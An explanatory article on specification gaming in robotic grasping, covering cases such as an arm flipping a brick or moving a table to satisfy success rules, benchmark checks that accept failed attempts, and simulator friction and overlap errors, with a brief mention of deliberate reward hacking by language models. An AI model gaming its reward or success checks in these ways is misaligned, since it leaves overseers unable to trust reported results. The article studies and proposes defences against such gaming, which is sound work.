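# Specification gaming in robotic grasping: how robots fake a successful grasp, and how to measure success so that they cannot

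## How robots learn to grasp and what it means to game the success signal

Specification gaming in robotic grasping occurs when a robot satisfies the test for a successful grasp without getting hold of the object. Robots learn to grasp by trial and error or by copying people. Either way, successful attempts have to be identified, whether by a rule in a simulator, a sensor in the fingers, a camera, a person or a neural network. Any of these methods can count an attempt as successful when the hand holds nothing. Training the robot on these results can then make such attempts more common.

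### Grippers, grasps and policies

A gripper is the tool at the end of a robot arm that grasps objects. The usual design has two flat fingers that close in parallel, like the jaws of a vice. *Grasp EveryThing (GET)* (2025), which presents a three-fingered alternative, notes that these parallel-jaw grippers have dominated industry and research for decades. Other robots have hands with several jointed fingers.

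A grasp is a hold under which the object moves with the hand and resists being pulled away. A mug balanced on closed fingers moves with the hand but isn't grasped, because a nudge would knock it off. The primer *Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping* (2016) describes grasping as restraining an object, and gives resistance to outside disturbances as an example of what the contacts should ensure. The formal version of this resistance is force closure. *DexVLG* (2025) defines a set of contact points as having force closure if the fingers can cancel any external force on the object with contact forces that stay within the limits of friction. Practical grasps often fall short of this. Two flat fingers touch the object at two small patches and resist twisting poorly, so a frying pan pinched by the end of its handle may withstand a straight pull and still swing.

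The policy is the learned controller that turns the robot's observations into movements. Its observations usually include camera images and proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joint angles, velocities, the gap between its fingers, and the load on its motors. A rollout is one recorded attempt by the policy, from start to finish.

Imitation learning builds a policy from demonstrations. In behavior cloning, its simplest form, a person guides the robot through the task many times, and the policy is trained to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded observation. This captures things that are hard to write down, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But the demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator met, and a slightly misaligned grasp can put the robot in one that nobody recorded.

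Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a numerical reward instead of demonstrations. The policy acts and receives a reward, and training makes actions followed by more reward more probable. The goal is to maximize the return, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) writes as a sum of rewards over an attempt, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where a factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. For grasping, the reward may be a single 1 or 0 at the end of the attempt. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source robot-learning library, reports that reinforcement learning with prior data, learned reward classifiers and human corrections can reach near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks within one to two hours of real-world training.

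Imitation needs no reward, but engineers often use a success check to decide which demonstrations to keep or which of several trained policies to deploy, and that check can be gamed. A newer approach, in which a language model writes the policy as a program, can also rely on a success check. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote such programs for simulated manipulation tasks and revised them after reading reports of how the programs had run. With Claude Opus 5.5, success on unseen task instances rose from 67% to 77% after two rounds of revision. The procedure keeps the version with the highest success score on a validation set.

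### Why success has to be inferred

A success detector is anything that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If engineers train the detector on data and then use its score to train a policy, it is a reward model. The ground-truth outcome is what happened to the object, established independently of the detector. A false success is an attempt that the detector accepts although the robot did not do the task.

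No instrument directly measures how secure a grasp is. Force closure means that the grasp can resist any force that might act on the object, but an evaluator can test only some of those forces. In simulation, *RobustDexGrasp* (2025) pushed objects at a random point and in a random direction with a force of 2.5 newtons, about the weight of a 250-gram bag of coffee. A grasp that withstands this push is probably sound, though a push from another side might still dislodge the object.

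Simpler measurements can mislead more badly. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) describes a trial in which two controllers each held the object steady, with the net force and torque on it close to zero. About 5.3 seconds after the object had risen 5 cm, one of them, a plain squeezing controller, lost contact and the object slipped free. A check at any moment in those first five seconds would have passed both. Different distributions of finger force can add up to the same net reading, so the reading could not distinguish the secure hold from the failing one. This single trial was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such slips happen.

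A simulator's physics engine gives the exact position of every object, but on a real robot the object's position has to be estimated from camera images. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of checking robot behavior, gives this as one reason why verifying a robot is harder than verifying mathematics or code. Even with exact positions, a rule that checks only where the object ended up can accept a run that failed the task.

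Every detector measures a proxy, something that usually accompanies a grasp. The same proxy often serves as both the training reward and the measure of success in published results. Most of the reinforcement-learning results in the survey come from LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks that uses one yes-or-no check for both. An error in that check would inflate both the reward and the published success rate.

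### Specification gaming and three kinds of shortcut

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This standard definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. Many authors call it reward hacking. By April 2020 the group had collected around 60 examples from existing lists and other researchers, spanning video games, simulated creatures and robot arms. The collection is good evidence that the problem takes many forms, but it can't show how common the problem is, because it includes only cases that someone noticed and thought worth reporting, with no count of the training runs where no gaming occurred.

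In grasping, it helps to sort the shortcuts by what goes wrong between the object and the verdict.

A perception shortcut makes it look as if the robot has grasped the object when it has not. In one of the DeepMind examples, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and the object, and the person judging the video mistook this for a grasp.

In a contact shortcut, the fingers register pressure or the simulator registers a collision between finger and object, as in a real grasp, but the robot has not secured the object. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as a daily practical issue, and its examples include a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task.

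In a scene shortcut, the camera and sensors may all be accurate, but something other than the grasp changes the measured quantity. The best-known case, also from the DeepMind post, is an arm that flipped a Lego brick upside down because its reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second camera exposes a hand that is only blocking the view. But if the success rule checks only the block's height, a second camera doesn't help when the robot has shoved the block up against a wall with closed fingers. Every camera would show the scene correctly, and the rule would still count it as a success.

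A policy that maps images to finger movements can game its reward without intending to deceive. Gammelli and colleagues explain that one family of reinforcement-learning methods estimates how good a situation is by averaging the rewards that followed it in past attempts. The average does not reflect how those rewards were earned, so if hovering in front of the object earned a 1 as reliably as lifting it did, the two situations get the same value, and training strengthens the actions that lead to either. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly blame the misspecified task rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed. Intent is harder to rule out in language models, for which MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports many cases in the past year that look deliberate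 and premeditated.

### Sorting with a score and training on it

A success detector that works well on recorded attempts can still be a poor training reward. Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses of a detector's verdict and order them by whether a process searches for high scores. The first two are curation, which picks the recordings that enter a training set, and ranking, which compares policies or checkpoints. In both, the candidates were produced without access to the score, so nothing steers them toward the detector's mistakes, which tend to average out. The other two uses are as a training reward and as a runtime gate, which decides whether a robot may carry out an action. There, the process generating the candidates keeps moving toward high scores, so one small region of wrongly high scores can be enough to spoil the result.

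Suppose, for illustration, that a robot makes 1,000 random attempts, of which 50 are real grasps. The detector accepts all 50, but also wrongly accepts 2% of the 950 failures, which is 19 attempts. It classifies 981 of the 1,000 attempts correctly, yet 19 of the 69 attempts it accepts, or 28%, are false successes.

The error hardly matters for ranking trained policies. If one policy grasps the object in 500 of 1,000 attempts and another in 600, the same detector would report 510 and 608 successes, so the better policy still ranks first by nearly the right margin. The share of false successes among accepted attempts also drops to about 2% or less, because trained policies fail less often and produce far more real grasps. The detector is least reliable early in training, when reinforcement learning from scratch depends on it most.

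What training does with the 28% depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the policy toward whatever the detector scores highly. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a result for the common case in which training also penalizes the policy for drifting from where it started. The ideal policy under that penalty reweights the original rollouts by the exponential of their score:

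$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times e^{\text{score}/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ means more pressure. In the illustration, accepted attempts score 1 and rejected ones score 0. With $\beta$ at one third, the odds of any accepted attempt relative to any rejected one rise by a factor of about 20. Real grasps rise from 5% of all attempts to 43%, and false successes rise from 1.9% to 16%. As $\beta$ shrinks further, rejected attempts nearly disappear and the mixture approaches 72% real grasps and 28% false successes. The formula does not remove the false successes, because the detector gives them the same score as real grasps.

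That calculation assumes the policy can reproduce real grasps and false successes equally well. Real grasps are often harder to reproduce, because closing two fingers on a small object takes more precision than hovering in roughly the right place. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 new attempts in each batch, each copying a randomly chosen accepted attempt from the batch before. Suppose also that it succeeds in copying a real grasp 60% of the time and a false success 90% of the time, and that the detector rejects every failed copy.

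| Batch | Accepted by the detector | Real grasps | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random attempts | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| 1 | 683 | 435 | 248 |
| 2 | 709 | 382 | 327 |
| 3 | 738 | 323 | 415 |
| 5 | 797 | 205 | 592 |

The number of accepted attempts rises in every batch, so anyone watching only the detector's figure would see steady improvement. But real grasps jump in the first batch and then fall by more than half, and by the fifth batch about three quarters of the accepted attempts are false. The 60% and 90% are arbitrary, and a real policy would also get better at grasping with practice. If real grasps were easier to copy than false ones, the false ones would dwindle instead.

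The table also shows why a check early in training can be falsely reassuring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a formal definition under which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can decrease the true reward. By that standard, the problem in the table starts only after the first batch, when real grasps begin to decline. But false successes had already grown thirteenfold by then, masked by a large increase in real grasps.

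An experiment on opening a drawer, rather than grasping, produced something close to that first batch. Wan and colleagues had remarked that robotics had yet to measure how a detector's agreement with people diverges from the quality of the policy it trains. Luo and colleagues then trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points. Wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object and the requested task fails, rose by 10.9 points. The false successes only had to outscore the attempts they could replace, not the real successes, and most of those attempts were failures that made little progress and scored low. Training from the same starting policy on the simulator's record of whether the drawer had opened raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear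 change in wrong-object failures.

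## Writing a success rule from object positions

The simplest success detector is a rule that a programmer writes using exact object positions from a simulator or, in a laboratory, a motion-tracking system. The rule doesn't have to interpret a camera image, so a false success usually means that the programmer left out a condition or measured the wrong thing. The flipped Lego brick resulted from such a rule.

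### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with three fingers to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy received the arm's joint angles and the exact position and orientation of both bricks. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds (150 steps of 50 milliseconds). The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added rewards for partial progress (reward shaping).

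| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.0 |

With these three rewards, learning stalled at grasping. The arm learned the whole task from ordinary starting positions only after the researchers added rewards that grew smoothly as the hand neared the first brick and as that brick neared its place on the second.

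The grasp condition does not mention fingers. Popov and colleagues justified this in their reward table on the grounds that such a height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is reasonable if the whole brick is 3 cm up, but a program has to measure the height of one point on the brick. While designing the rewards, the researchers used "the wrong reference point on the brick", and the policy learned to flip the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was on the bottom face, which rises when the brick is flipped.

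The geometry is easy to check. The paper gives no brick dimensions, so assume a plain block 4 cm tall, 4 cm wide and 8 cm long. If its center is at height $z_c$ and the block is tilted by an angle $\theta$ from upright, the center of its bottom face is at height

$$z_b = z_c - \frac{h}{2}\cos\theta, \qquad h = 4\text{ cm}.$$

For an upright block on the table, this gives $2 - 2 = 0$ cm. If the block is upside down, $\cos\theta$ is $-1$ and the calculated height is $2 + 2 = 4$ cm, which passes the 3 cm test even though the block is still on the table.

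| Pose of the block | Center of bottom face | Center of block | Lowest corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| Upside down on the table | 4 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| Standing on its end | 4 cm | 4 cm | 0 cm |
| Upright on top of another such block | 4 cm | 6 cm | 4 cm |
| Held upright in the hand | 3.5 cm | 5.5 cm | 3.5 cm |

Measuring the height of the block's center would stop a flipped block from counting as a success, but would still accept a block standing on its end. Measuring the lowest corner works for every rotation, because a block resting on the table always has a corner at height zero. But the lowest corner is also above the table when the block sits on top of another block, so a height test alone can't establish a grasp.

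Accounts of the case differ on how the reward was calculated, which affects the explanation of why the arm flipped the brick. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in their post that the arm earned reward for the height of the brick's bottom face, which sounds as if a higher face earned more. They also wrote that the arm could not be touching the brick, but the reward table in the original paper does not include this condition. The table gives a fixed reward of 0.25 for any height above 3 cm. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the public list of such cases, also describes a threshold, and one of the post's authors later confirmed it. If reward had grown with height, flipping would have been a poor strategy, because lifting the brick as far as the arm could reach would have earned much more. With a fixed reward, a flip and a lift earn the same, and the flip is easier.

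### When holding on pays better than finishing

Popov and colleagues report two other failures from the same period of reward design. In one, the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking because the rewards for reaching and grasping did not depend on how the hand held the brick. In the other, the arm did not stack at all, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward.

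Policies that stacked reliably had average returns above 100 in attempts of 150 steps, so the arm must have received reward at every step. Suppose it has raised the brick with 100 steps left. Holding on earns 0.25 a step, or 25 in total. Setting the brick down earns nearly 100 if the bricks lock together and close to nothing if the brick tumbles away. Leaving aside discounting and second tries, setting it down has a higher expected return only if it works more than a quarter of the time. A policy that has only just learned to grasp will usually succeed less often than that, so it learns to hold on.

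There is a known way to give partial rewards without this side effect. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. The designer gives each situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it looks, and pays only for changes in it:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If a raised brick has a potential of 0.25 and everything else has zero, the arm gains 0.25 when the brick goes up and loses it when the brick comes down. With $\gamma = 1$ and the potential set to zero at the end of the attempt, these rewards cancel out, whatever the arm does. Holding the brick longer adds no reward. Flipping it adds none overall either, even if the program still measures the wrong point, although that mistake could waste training time by drawing the arm toward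 flips.

Popov and colleagues instead started attempts partway through the task, in states taken from a controller that could already stack. From those states, a reward for the finished stack alone was enough to learn the task. Every training run produced a robust policy within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. The drawback is that this method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator.

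Over 1,000 random starts, the trained policies succeeded in 99.2% of attempts at grasping, 98.2% of attempts at stacking a brick already in the hand, and 95.5% of attempts at the full task. The full-task result is the best evidence of real grasping, because an arm that only flips a brick on the table never completes a stack. The grasping task counted a brick as grasped when it rose above 3 cm.

### The arm that moved the table

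A 2018 case involved pushing rather than grasping, but its success rule also relied on exact object positions. OpenAI's report *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* introduced a set of simulated tasks for a Fetch robot arm, all with a yes-or-no reward. In one of them, FetchPush, the simulator locks the gripper closed and the arm has to push a block to a target position on a table, according to *Push*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for the task. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a report from a user named Chopra that a trained arm got the block to the target by moving the table.

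The block did end up in the right place, because friction carries it along when the table slides. A rule that compares the block's position with a fixed point in the room counts this as a success, just as it would a push. The training method may have helped the robot learn to move the table. Chopra used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the block ended up. If the robot accidentally bumps the table and shifts the block by 10 cm, the method treats that attempt as a successful example of moving a block 10 cm.

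Bolting the simulated table to the floor removes the exploit. Defining the target as a spot on the table also removes it, because the target then moves with the table and shoving the table no longer helps.

Wan and colleagues write that researchers have so far shown that language models, but not robot policies, can learn to pass a final-state check without doing the task. The FetchPush arm looks like a counterexample, but the evidence is a user's bug report rather than a controlled experiment.

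### Reward code written by language models

Engineers can now have a language model write the reward. In Eureka, one of the systems in the survey by Wan and colleagues, the model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task and writes several reward functions in Python. The system trains a policy on each, compares the policies on the simulator's measure of the task, and has the model revise the best reward. This comparison can expose a reward that teaches the wrong behavior, but only if the simulator's measure is right. If that measure counted flipped bricks as successes, Eureka would favor rewards that teach flipping. Code-as-Monitor uses a model to write checks that run during an attempt. It confirms that the code runs but has no similar comparison to test whether the code matches the task.

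GPT-4o's attempts at rewards for two Fetch tasks show what a single draft can miss. For FetchSlide, in which the arm has to send an object sliding to a target, it wrote

$$r = -d - 0.01\,\lVert a\rVert,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the size of the movement command. There is no bonus for arriving, so a near miss earns almost as much as a success. After 500,000 simulation steps, the policy succeeded in 14% of test attempts, and the correlation between an attempt's reward and its success was only 0.28. Revising the reward in the style of Eureka raised these figures to 64% and 0.87. On FetchPickAndPlace, which does require a grasp, the first draft included a bonus for success. The correlation was already 0.88, and revision raised success from 37% to 52%. The weak correlation on FetchSlide doesn't prove gaming, since a policy that is simply bad at sliding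 also produces near misses.

These drafts were "physics-blind", meaning they did not penalize jerky movements or dropped objects. Adding such penalties to the revised rewards made sliding gentler and left success almost unchanged, at 62%. On FetchPickAndPlace, the same penalties cut success from 52% to 3% because they discouraged the contact and small corrections that grasping requires.

### How often benchmark rules are wrong

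Benchmarks are shared sets of tasks on which researchers compare policies. In most simulated benchmarks, a hand-written rule about object positions determines success. Some of these rules, such as those in LIBERO, are also used as training rewards, but until recently there were few figures on how often they are wrong.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the success rules for 142 tasks in the benchmarks RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. A language model read each task's instruction and the code of its rule, and proposed situations where the rule would not match the instruction. It then built each situation in the unmodified simulator, and a separate model judged the rendered images without seeing the code. The search found 61 distinct errors in 49 tasks. In 40 of the errors the rule accepted a failed attempt, and in the other 21 it rejected a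 successful one. Two people reviewed every case and agreed with all 61.

Many of the errors in RoboTwin occur because the success rule checks the command sent to the gripper instead of the state of the fingers. In one task, the robot has to place a computer mouse on a stand. The rule checks that the mouse is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and that the gripper has received the command to open, but it ignores height. If the robot holds the mouse 21 cm above the stand and sends the command, the attempt ends as a success before the fingers have moved. Song and colleagues let the simulation continue in ten cases of this kind, and every object dropped into the right place or stayed in the hand meant to receive it. Ending the attempt early is therefore harmless when the policy would go on to let go, but the rule gives the same credit to a policy that would stop after sending the command.

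Of the other two benchmarks, RoboCasa365 is mostly too lenient. For example, it counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. RoboDojo is mostly too strict, and rejects a figure 8 that the robot has placed turned 180 degrees, although it looks identical.

Song and colleagues then repaired the rules and scored the same rollouts from released policies with both versions.

| Benchmark | Policy | Success, original rule | Success, repaired rule | Original successes that were false |
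|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 6.2% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

The RoboTwin figures cover all 50 of its tasks. The figures for the other benchmarks cover only tasks with a known error, so they overstate the problem for those benchmarks as a whole. Weaker RoboTwin policies have a larger share of false successes among their accepted attempts, as in the earlier illustration with 1,000 attempts.

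The averages also hide large errors on individual tasks. On a bell-pressing task, the repaired rule cut X-VLA's success rate from 95% to 20% and π0.5's to zero, because the simulator had reported contact when the gripper had stopped in the air above the bell. Of π0.5's 50 false successes across RoboTwin, 19 were presses without contact and 15 were successes that did not last. Only 7 came from mistaking a gripper command for a grasp, so these totals are better evidence about manipulation in general than about grasping.

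A bottle-disposal task in RoboTwin comes closer to a faked grasp. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to speed up a policy by approximating its calculations, and found that some of the faster versions scored higher than the original. In one attempt, the robot was supposed to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. Instead, it knocked the bottle off the table without grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that the rule counted as the bin. The researchers added a condition that the gripper must be above the bin shortly before the bottle falls. The original policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while two of the faster versions fell from 28% to 22%. In a task from another benchmark, VLABench, the rule accepted a drink that the robot had dropped while taking it out of a fridge. Requiring controlled removal cut one faster version's success rate from 19%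 to 9%, so about half of its successes had been drops or other uncontrolled removals.

Repairing the rules did not change the ranking of the policies in Song and colleagues' comparison, but it sometimes changed the ranking in Chen and colleagues' comparison. This is probably because Chen and colleagues compared near-copies of a single policy, where a gap of a few points decides the order. Neither group trained a policy on a flawed rule, so their figures don't show how many more false successes such training would produce.

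A benchmark can also count an attempt as a success before the robot moves. Chen and colleagues found that a RoboCasa task of carrying something from one counter to another could use the same counter for both. On LIBERO, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, got scores at or near the best reported with a small model that could not read the instruction. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a robot can pick out the object someone names.

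A strict rule can also fail a robot that followed its instruction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed attempts by OpenRUA, a system that controls robots through written programs. In about a quarter of those attempts, the rule contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction did not mention.

### Building a stronger rule clause by clause

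A better grasp rule can start from the corrected height test. The object's lowest point must be at least 3 cm above the table, and it must not have been that high when the attempt began. Each clause added to this test blocks a particular exploit but also rejects some real grasps. The tolerances below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

The rule should require both fingers to press on the object. It should check this from the forces on the fingers, as the repaired rules by Song and colleagues do, because a command to close gives little information about what is between them. This requirement excludes a brick balanced on the back of the hand and a bottle flying through the air, but it also rejects a mug hanging securely from one finger through its handle. It also depends on the simulator to report contact correctly, and the bell task shows that it may not.

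The object must touch nothing except the hand. Otherwise a robot could squeeze a brick that is standing on another brick and pass both the finger and height checks. This rule also excludes an object that the robot has pushed up a wall. In a crowded bin, it makes the reward come later and less often, because a well-held object may lean on its neighbors until it is nearly out. A towel held by one corner might never pass, because the rest of it still lies on the table.

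The object must keep a fixed pose relative to the hand. If $p(t)$ is the object's position as measured from the hand, the rule might require

$$\lVert p(t) - p(t_0)\rVert \le 1\text{ cm}$$

from the moment $t_0$ when the object leaves the table, with a similar limit of perhaps 10 degrees on rotation. This detects an object sliding out of the fingers while it is still high in the air. It also rejects a pan that swings down and then hangs steadily, or a grip that the robot deliberately adjusts.

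The choice of tolerance can change which of two policies scores higher. In a scanning task, Chen and colleagues found that the original policy had a lower success rate than a faster version (31% versus 36%) when the rule allowed 25 mm of sideways error, but a higher one (58% versus 50%) when it allowed 50 mm. Reporting a comparison at several tolerances is safer than reporting it at one.

These conditions must all hold for a set time. Song and colleagues require one second. In one of their cases, a stack of three blocks passed the original rule but was falling within 60 milliseconds. Requiring one second also keeps a throw from counting as a success, even without the clause about fingers, because an object has to rise about 1.2 m to stay in free flight that long. It does not catch slower failures, such as the squeezing controller described earlier, which held its object for more than five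 seconds before dropping it.

The wait makes early learning harder. At 50 milliseconds a step, one second is 20 steps. If a policy early in training has a 90% chance of keeping hold of the object at each step, it will be rewarded for about 12% of its lifts ($0.9^{20}$) instead of all of them.

Other objects, including the table, must stay where they were. This requirement would have stopped the FetchPush arm and discourages a robot from sweeping obstacles aside to reach its target. In clutter, though, even a careful grasp often nudges something, so a tolerance of a centimeter or two is more practical than forbidding or penalizing all movement, an option that Luo and colleagues tested in *CriticHack*.

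If five clauses in a success rule each independently reject 3% of real grasps, the full rule accepts only 86% of them. In an evaluation, this makes every policy look somewhat worse than it is. In training, it also changes what the policy learns, because a robot that never earns reward for hooking a mug by its handle will stop trying that grasp.

Giving the robot a small reward for each clause it satisfies can speed up learning, but it brings back the problem of the arm that would not let go. A robot rewarded at every step for touching the object with both fingers can get a high total reward by just touching it. Potential-based rewards avoid this, and so does starting attempts close to success.

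The finished rule needs testing for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected grasps. Song and colleagues tested their repaired rules on the staged situations that had exposed the original errors, and on 1,233 attempts by the benchmarks' scripted experts to check that the rules still accepted correct work. A scripted expert tends to do a task the same way each time, so the tests for a grasp rule should also include unusual but sound grasps. Searching for loopholes took an average of only $0.78 in language-model fees and 18 minutes per task. But about two thirds of the cases in which the rule gave the predicted verdict failed the image check, often because the situation could arise only if a program placed the object there directly. Adding a clause for each such situation would make the rule reject real grasps to prevent tricks that no robot could perform.

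## Contact errors in simulators that make false grasps count

Even a carefully written grasp rule relies on finger forces, contacts and object positions that the simulator calculates. If those calculations are wrong, the rule can accept a hold that no real hand could achieve. Adding conditions to the rule may not help, because they use the same faulty values.

### How a simulator computes contact

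A physics simulator advances in short time steps. At each step it finds which bodies touch, calculates the forces between them, and uses those forces to update their velocities and positions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered hands and found that step lengths are rarely published. One published length is 1/120 of a second, which the widely used simulator Isaac Gym uses when simulating a model called the Shadow Hand.

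To find contacts quickly, simulators use simplified collision shapes instead of the detailed surfaces that appear on screen. A common simplification is a convex hull, which has no hollows or holes, so the opening in a mug's handle becomes solid and the fingers can press on material that isn't there. In *Morphometric Imitation* (2026), the collision surfaces lay up to a few millimeters outside the visible objects. Measuring contact against the collision surface instead of the visible one changed the paper's main contact score by less than 5 points out of 100. But for a thin object or a narrow handle, a few millimeters could decide whether the fingers touch it at all.

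Bodies can also overlap. A finger closing at 20 cm per second travels 1.7 mm in 1/120 of a second, so it may already be inside the object when the simulator detects the contact. The simulator then applies a normal force, perpendicular to the surface, to push the bodies apart. Many simulators let some overlap remain, because perfectly rigid contact makes the equations hard to solve. In the simplest version, the contact behaves like a stiff spring:

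$$N = k\,d$$

$N$ is the normal force, $d$ is the depth of the overlap and $k$ is the stiffness. With a force of 5 newtons, a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per meter leaves an overlap of 1 mm, and a stiffness of 500 leaves 10 mm. Abuelsamen points out that the depth depends on a setting that someone chose.

Friction acts along the surface and resists sliding up to a limit:

$$F_t \le \mu N$$

$F_t$ is the friction force and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which depends on the two materials. This limit is the same in every direction along the surface, so it forms a circle. Some simulators replace the circle with a square to simplify the calculation. If the square encloses the circle, friction along its diagonals can be 41% too strong.

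Finally, the simulator has to solve for all the contact forces together, since each affects the others. It usually corrects its estimate repeatedly and stops before reaching an exact answer. Grasping is hard to solve because a heavy hand holds a light object at many points. Abuelsamen cites a comparison by Le Lidec and colleagues in which solvers that treat one contact at a time added false jamming forces, which disappeared only once the object slid. More normal force permits more friction, so such false forces could make a weak grip look secure.

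### Excess friction

Suppose two flat fingers hold a 0.5 kg block from opposite sides, each pressing with force $N$. Friction at the two contacts has to support the block's weight:

$$2\mu N \ge mg = 0.5 \times 9.8 = 4.9 \text{ newtons}$$

If the simulator sets $\mu$ to 1, each finger needs to press with only 2.45 newtons, so a policy that presses with 3 newtons per finger holds the block comfortably. If $\mu$ is 0.5 on the real robot, the same squeeze supports only 3 newtons of weight and the block slips out. The success rule was still applied correctly, because the grasp did hold in the simulator. A reward that penalizes effort makes this failure more likely, because it favors the lightest squeeze that works in the simulator.

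*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, reports that policies trained to grasp objects from a table frequently exploit unrealistic physics, typically friction. The resulting grasps include precarious two-finger pinches that fail on real hands. This is a general observation from developers, so it doesn't establish how often the problem occurs.

Sometimes researchers add the excess friction themselves. ManipTrans, one of the methods in Abuelsamen's survey, sets friction above its real value to make up for the lack of soft skin in the simulation. A soft fingertip spreads over a surface and can grip better than a rigid one. But the hardware demonstration replays recorded motions and has no reported success rate, so it can't confirm that the chosen friction was realistic.

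Real friction can also be lower than expected because the object deforms. *PGDG* (2026) tested policies for two-armed manipulation in 40 real trials on each of four tasks, and unexpected slipping was the most common failure. The paper attributed the slipping mainly to differences in friction and softness, because the real cardboard object crushed slightly where the robot touched it and the simulated one was rigid. These failures don't show that the policies had learned to exploit friction, since a policy that hadn't could fail for the same reason.

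### Fingers inside the object

If several parts of the hand have sunk into an object, the simulator pushes the object away from each of them. Those pushes can cancel out and hold the object in place, even without friction.

*D-Grasp* (2021) reports both overlap and holding, although for a simulated human hand rather than a robot's. The researchers placed each object in a hand whose pose was held by simulated motors, and checked whether the object stayed put for five seconds. They also trained a policy that started with the hand away from the object and aimed for the same kinds of pose. They measured overlap separately, using detailed models of the hand and objects.

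| Source of the hand pose | Control | Overlap | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human grasps | Fixed pose | 4.59 cm³ | 31% |
| Recorded grasps, fingers moved to the surface | Fixed pose | 9.23 cm³ | 39% |
| Recorded human grasps | Learned policy | 1.75 cm³ | 70% |
| Poses generated by a model | Fixed pose | 5.21 cm³ | 31% |
| Poses estimated from images | Fixed pose | 14.94 cm³ | 67% |
| Poses estimated from images | Learned policy | 2.67 cm³ | 88% |

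Among the fixed poses, the ones with the most overlap held best. Those estimated from images overlapped the object by about a tablespoon of volume and held more than twice as often as the generated ones. Overlap may not fully explain this, because the image-based method also optimized where the fingers touched. But Abuelsamen quotes a warning from *D-Grasp* that objects can become "entangled within the hand mesh" and be unable to fall.

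The learned policy held objects more often and with much less overlap, so its success evidently did not depend on deep overlap. Its measured overlap inside the simulator was zero, and the 2.67 cm³ of overlap appeared only when the researchers replaced the simplified shapes with detailed ones.

A published success rate can include overlap failures. Abuelsamen describes a simulated handover by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues in which one robot hand takes an object from another. The often-quoted success rate of 94%, from 100 attempts with a short prism, includes cases where the simulator failed to resolve the collision and the object passed through the giver's hand. Those cases are false successes because a real object can't pass through a hand.

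There is less evidence that policies learn to seek overlap during training. None of the methods in Abuelsamen's survey reports how far the hand sank into the object under the simulated physics used to train its policy. Without that measurement, a policy that wedges objects in place looks the same in the results as one that grasps them.

### Physics errors and surprising solutions

An odd grasp isn't necessarily a physics error. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 2015 experiment from a paper by Ecarlat and colleagues, and the paper's title describes an evolutionary search for varied ways to manipulate objects. The researchers had deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper, but the arm forced it open by hitting a box.

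This is best classed as a surprising but physically valid solution, because a hard enough push can open real fingers if their joints give way. The mistake was to assume that a disabled gripper would stay shut. It would be a physics error if the simulated joints yielded to a force that the real ones could resist. Real joints might resist it if, for example, they use gears that are very hard to turn from the output side.

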